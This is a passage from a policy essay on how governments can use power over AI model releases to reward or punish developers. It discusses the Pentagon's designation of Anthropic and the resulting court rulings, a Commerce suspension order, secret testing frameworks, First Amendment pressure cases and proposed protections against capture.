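Government testers depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and could earn far more by working for them.

Research on other agencies gives mixed evidence about whether the prospect of a private-sector job makes officials lenient. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) mostly found the opposite among lawyers at the US financial regulator. Those who later moved to private practice had often pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps to demonstrate their skills.

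Nobody has done a comparable study of AI testers. CAISI's reported praise for Fable's old safeguards could reflect its dependence on Anthropic, or the safeguards could have been good. This dependence did not protect Anthropic in June, because Commerce's political leadership issued the order.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The clearest evidence that officials may punish a developer comes from a dispute over military contracts. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts. US defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

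That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept those terms.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

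Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 pm the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

The Pentagon completed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated three days after the public announcements. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during military operations, and that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March he emailed Amodei about a possible contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

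The designation punished Anthropic for its choice of restrictions, though it did not order the company to withdraw Claude from the public. Officials wanted Anthropic to restrict its models less in February and more in June, so a government can use a power over releases to push a developer in either direction.

### Two courts reach different results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* explains that proving retaliation required Anthropic to show that its protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the punishment, and that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

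Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She relied on the timing, the officials' own words and the lack of security complaints before the dispute became public. She also found undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. MeriTalk reports that her ruling permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to lawfully choose another supplier.

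The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority said the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for the company's views on regulation. It noted that restrictions trained into Claude had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. It also cited a dispute over the use of Claude in an overseas military operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

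The difference comes partly from the wording of the laws. The law before Lin covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, whereas the one before the appeals court covers "any person" and lists a broader range of harmful acts. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the second law was meant for hostile states rather than a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

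The courts disagreed about motive, and the wording does not explain why. The Pentagon had a real interest in knowing that its software would follow its orders, but it could have met that interest by changing suppliers. The ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic is much harder to explain without a wish to punish the company. The argument that the government retaliated is therefore strongest for the broad February directives and weaker for the narrower exclusion that the appeals court reviewed.

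On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The trade association CCIA also warns of uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

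### Was the June order retaliation?

Several facts support the claim that the June order was also retaliation. Anthropic was still suing the Pentagon, and Rasser notes that Michael had called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex" on social media. The order came two days after Amodei published a major essay on AI policy, and it left other models with similar abilities on sale. The government gave Anthropic little explanation and had done no public testing that could justify such a severe remedy.

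Other facts count against it. The complaint came from Amazon and reached the Treasury, and the Commerce Department issued the order, so the officials involved were not the ones who had quarrelled with Anthropic in February. Lin's ruling also describes "productive and constructive" talks between Amodei and senior White House officials on 17 April, and cites reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos. The government lifted the order within 18 days, and Anthropic's announced commitments concerned security rather than politics.

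Two weeks after the June order, officials restrained OpenAI's GPT-5.6 too. They had no known quarrel with OpenAI, which had agreed to supply the Pentagon just as Anthropic was losing its place there, so this is the best evidence that they were worried about hacking ability in general. However, Anthropic got a binding order with a threat of criminal charges, while OpenAI got a request. Timing may explain some of the difference, because Fable was already public and GPT-5.6's release could wait. Officials may also have wanted to look consistent by then, so their treatment of OpenAI is only indirect evidence of their motives on 12 June.

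The public evidence makes retaliation plausible but does not prove it. In February the president and the defence secretary attacked Anthropic's attitude and ideology in the same posts that announced its punishment. Nothing comparable has emerged about the Commerce letter. Even the Center for American Progress, which accuses the administration of punishing its enemies, accepts that another administration might have taken similar action.

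Officials may also have had mixed motives. If they already distrusted Anthropic, they may have believed the report more readily and looked less hard for a milder remedy. A court would then ask whether they would have issued the same order against a developer they liked. Internal messages from 11 and 12 June could help answer this, especially if they showed whether Pentagon officials took part and whether anyone proposed requiring only a patch.

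### The secret framework and its favours

The administration's testing framework gives officials another way to help or hurt developers. Officials have not published the framework or a list of who gets early access to new models. Conner notes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

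Early access is valuable because a bank that can use a new model three weeks before its competitors can repair its software before they do. The Center for American Progress, where Conner works, describes two hypothetical abuses. In one, officials give the Republican Party early access before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. In the other, a president blocks one company's model while approving a model from a rival in which his family has invested. The think tank offers no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders could not easily detect such abuses under the present secrecy.

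There is better evidence that the government will trade approvals for unrelated benefits. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. Export law forbids the Commerce Department from charging fees for licence applications. Ten months after the chip deal, the department used the same law against Anthropic, although nobody has shown that it asked Anthropic for money.

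Officials have a fair reason to keep the details of a hacking test secret, because attackers could learn from them and developers could train their models to pass. That reason does not justify hiding which models the framework covers, how long a review may take, how officials choose early users, or how a developer can object. The administration could publish those rules and keep the test questions classified.

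Criticism also comes from libertarians. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk.

### Requests that escape review

A company can challenge a written order in court, but an informal request often gives it nothing to challenge. The government can say the company acted voluntarily, and the company usually wants to stay on good terms with officials who will see its next model.

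The Supreme Court has ruled that informal government pressure can violate the First Amendment. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It had no power to ban books, but its notices mentioned that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the listed books, and he stopped selling them. The Court ruled for the publishers who sued, reasoning that people do not lightly ignore thinly veiled threats from officials.

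In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, a New York financial regulator, had pressured insurers to stop doing business with it. The group said she offered to go easy on one insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer cooperated. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed. It held that a plaintiff must show that the official's conduct could reasonably be understood, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts can consider the official's tone and powers, whether the official mentioned consequences, and whether the recipient felt threatened.

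A developer in OpenAI's position could meet part of this test, because Commerce had just shown that it could take a model off the market, and OpenAI changed its launch plans when officials asked. But no threat to OpenAI has become public, and the company described the process as cooperation. The developer would also have to show that officials wanted to suppress speech, though they appear to have been worried about GPT-5.6's hacking abilities. It is also unsettled whether releasing a model is protected speech.

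The case would be much stronger if officials delayed a model's release until the developer changed the model's answers about politics. It would be stronger still if a developer criticised the administration and officials then hinted that its next release might take longer. Judge Lin relied partly on *Vullo* when she rejected the government's argument that a contract dispute could not involve protected speech.

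Customers could sue even if the developer did not. The publishers in *Bantam* won even though the state had pressured their distributor rather than them. But in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by social media users and two states because they could not show a sufficient link between government pressure and the platforms' decisions. OpenAI's customers would have found that link easier to show, because the company said publicly that the limited preview was the government's idea. They would still have faced the question about speech, and the preview lasted only thirteen days.

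Even a successful plaintiff may get little. After *Vullo* returned to the lower courts, an appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A practical remedy would be to require officials to put every request to delay or limit a release in writing, stating its legal basis, the reasons for it and what happens if the developer refuses.

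### Which protections would help

Published findings would help most against a rival's false report, because independent experts could check it. Rasser would require unclassified findings in every case. Officials should have to write these findings before acting. Lin could see that the reasons for the supply chain designation came after two of the three actions she reviewed. But officials can learn to give neutral reasons for a political decision and put the important evidence in a classified annex.

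A rule of equal treatment makes it harder to hide favouritism behind neutral reasons. Before suspending one model, officials would run the same tests on comparable models and explain any difference in treatment. In June this would have shown that other models on sale could do the work described in the Amazon report. In an emergency, officials might have to act first and compare within a few days. They would also need a fair way to choose the comparable models, or they could leave out a favoured company's models.

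Fixed terms may protect an agency's leaders from dismissal less than they seem to. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court allowed the president to fire the single director of a consumer agency at will. In 2025 it let President Trump remove members of two independent boards while their lawsuits continued. Congress may not be able to prevent a dismissal, but it could still make one politically harder by requiring written reasons.

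Public funding would end an agency's dependence on industry fees, but politicians could still cut its budget after an unwelcome finding. Multi-year funding would reduce that risk.

Cooling-off rules bar officials from joining a company they have regulated until a set period has passed. This addresses the temptation to favour a possible employer, but AI changes so fast that a tester's skills could be obsolete after a two-year ban, and the government already struggles to hire. A better rule might bar testers from contacting their old agency on an employer's behalf for two years after they leave, and require current testers to step aside from cases involving a company with which they are discussing a job.

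Court review works only if it is fast. Lin issued her first injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is quick for a federal court, but the June restrictions lasted only 18 days. The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges compared the military's needs during an active conflict with a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". A victory now would not easily bring back the Pentagon's classified AI work, about 90 per cent of which had moved off Anthropic's models by September, according to Constantin.

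A congressional override would be a weak check on a president who restricted a developer because of a grudge. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to cancel an executive action. In 2019 Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency declaration at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto. Restrictions that expired after a few months unless Congress voted to extend them would be more effective, because the president could not use a veto to prolong them.

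### Would an agency be worse?

Some critics argue that industry would capture any agency with power over releases, or that politicians would use it. Stigler's example of airline regulation is a good warning about capture. The Civil Aeronautics Board used formal procedures to protect established airlines for decades.

Rasser replies that the present system already has this problem. He argues that without an agency, decisions depend on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number", and that a statutory agency must carry less risk than that. He would add competing outside evaluators, audits by Congress's watchdog, and a date on which the agency's authority expires unless Congress renews it.

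Rasser's argument is persuasive about emergency orders. Officials already issue them, so giving that power to an agency that has to test claims and publish findings would add limits without adding much power. His argument is less persuasive about the 30-day review he proposes before every frontier release, because it would create a regular point of control where none formally exists, and a captured agency could use it to delay one newcomer after another. He also uses the word "capture" too loosely, since the June order was a single episode and Amazon's intent is unknown.

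Congress could reduce the risk by adopting the automatic deadline from OpenAI's proposal, while letting the agency block a release with a written finding of serious danger. Officials then couldn't block a newcomer by ignoring its application, although an overworked agency might miss a danger before the deadline.

### Evidence that an order was captured

Carpenter and Moss's test can be adapted to a single order by asking what a neutral official would have done with the same evidence. If the order departed from that, investigators would look for someone who gained from the difference and acted to bring it about. The strongest evidence would include:

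- The order or its technical findings copied a rival's draft without independent testing.
- Officials knew that a favoured developer's model had the same flaw and left it alone.
- They rejected a milder remedy that their own experts recommended, after contact with someone who stood to gain.
- They lifted the order in return for something unrelated to the danger, such as a payment, a political endorsement or a change in the model's opinions.

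A meeting between a chief executive and a minister is weak evidence of capture or favouritism, since companies often have good reasons to report dangers. A rival's higher sales during a suspension are also weak evidence, because almost any suspension will benefit some rival.

A neutral official would probably have sought testing and a patch before issuing the June suspension order. But the public evidence does not show that a company sought the suspension for its own benefit, so the order is better evidence of a bad process than of capture.

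Two public cases are also too few to reveal a pattern of favouritism. Officials could publish, after a delay, a list of every credible report they received about a frontier model and what they did in response. Suppose reports about the government's critics led to suspensions 80% of the time, while equally serious reports about its allies did so 10% of the time. That would be strong evidence of favouritism, even if each order looked reasonable by itself. The list would have to include informal requests, because officials could otherwise use them to favour allies without it showing on the list.
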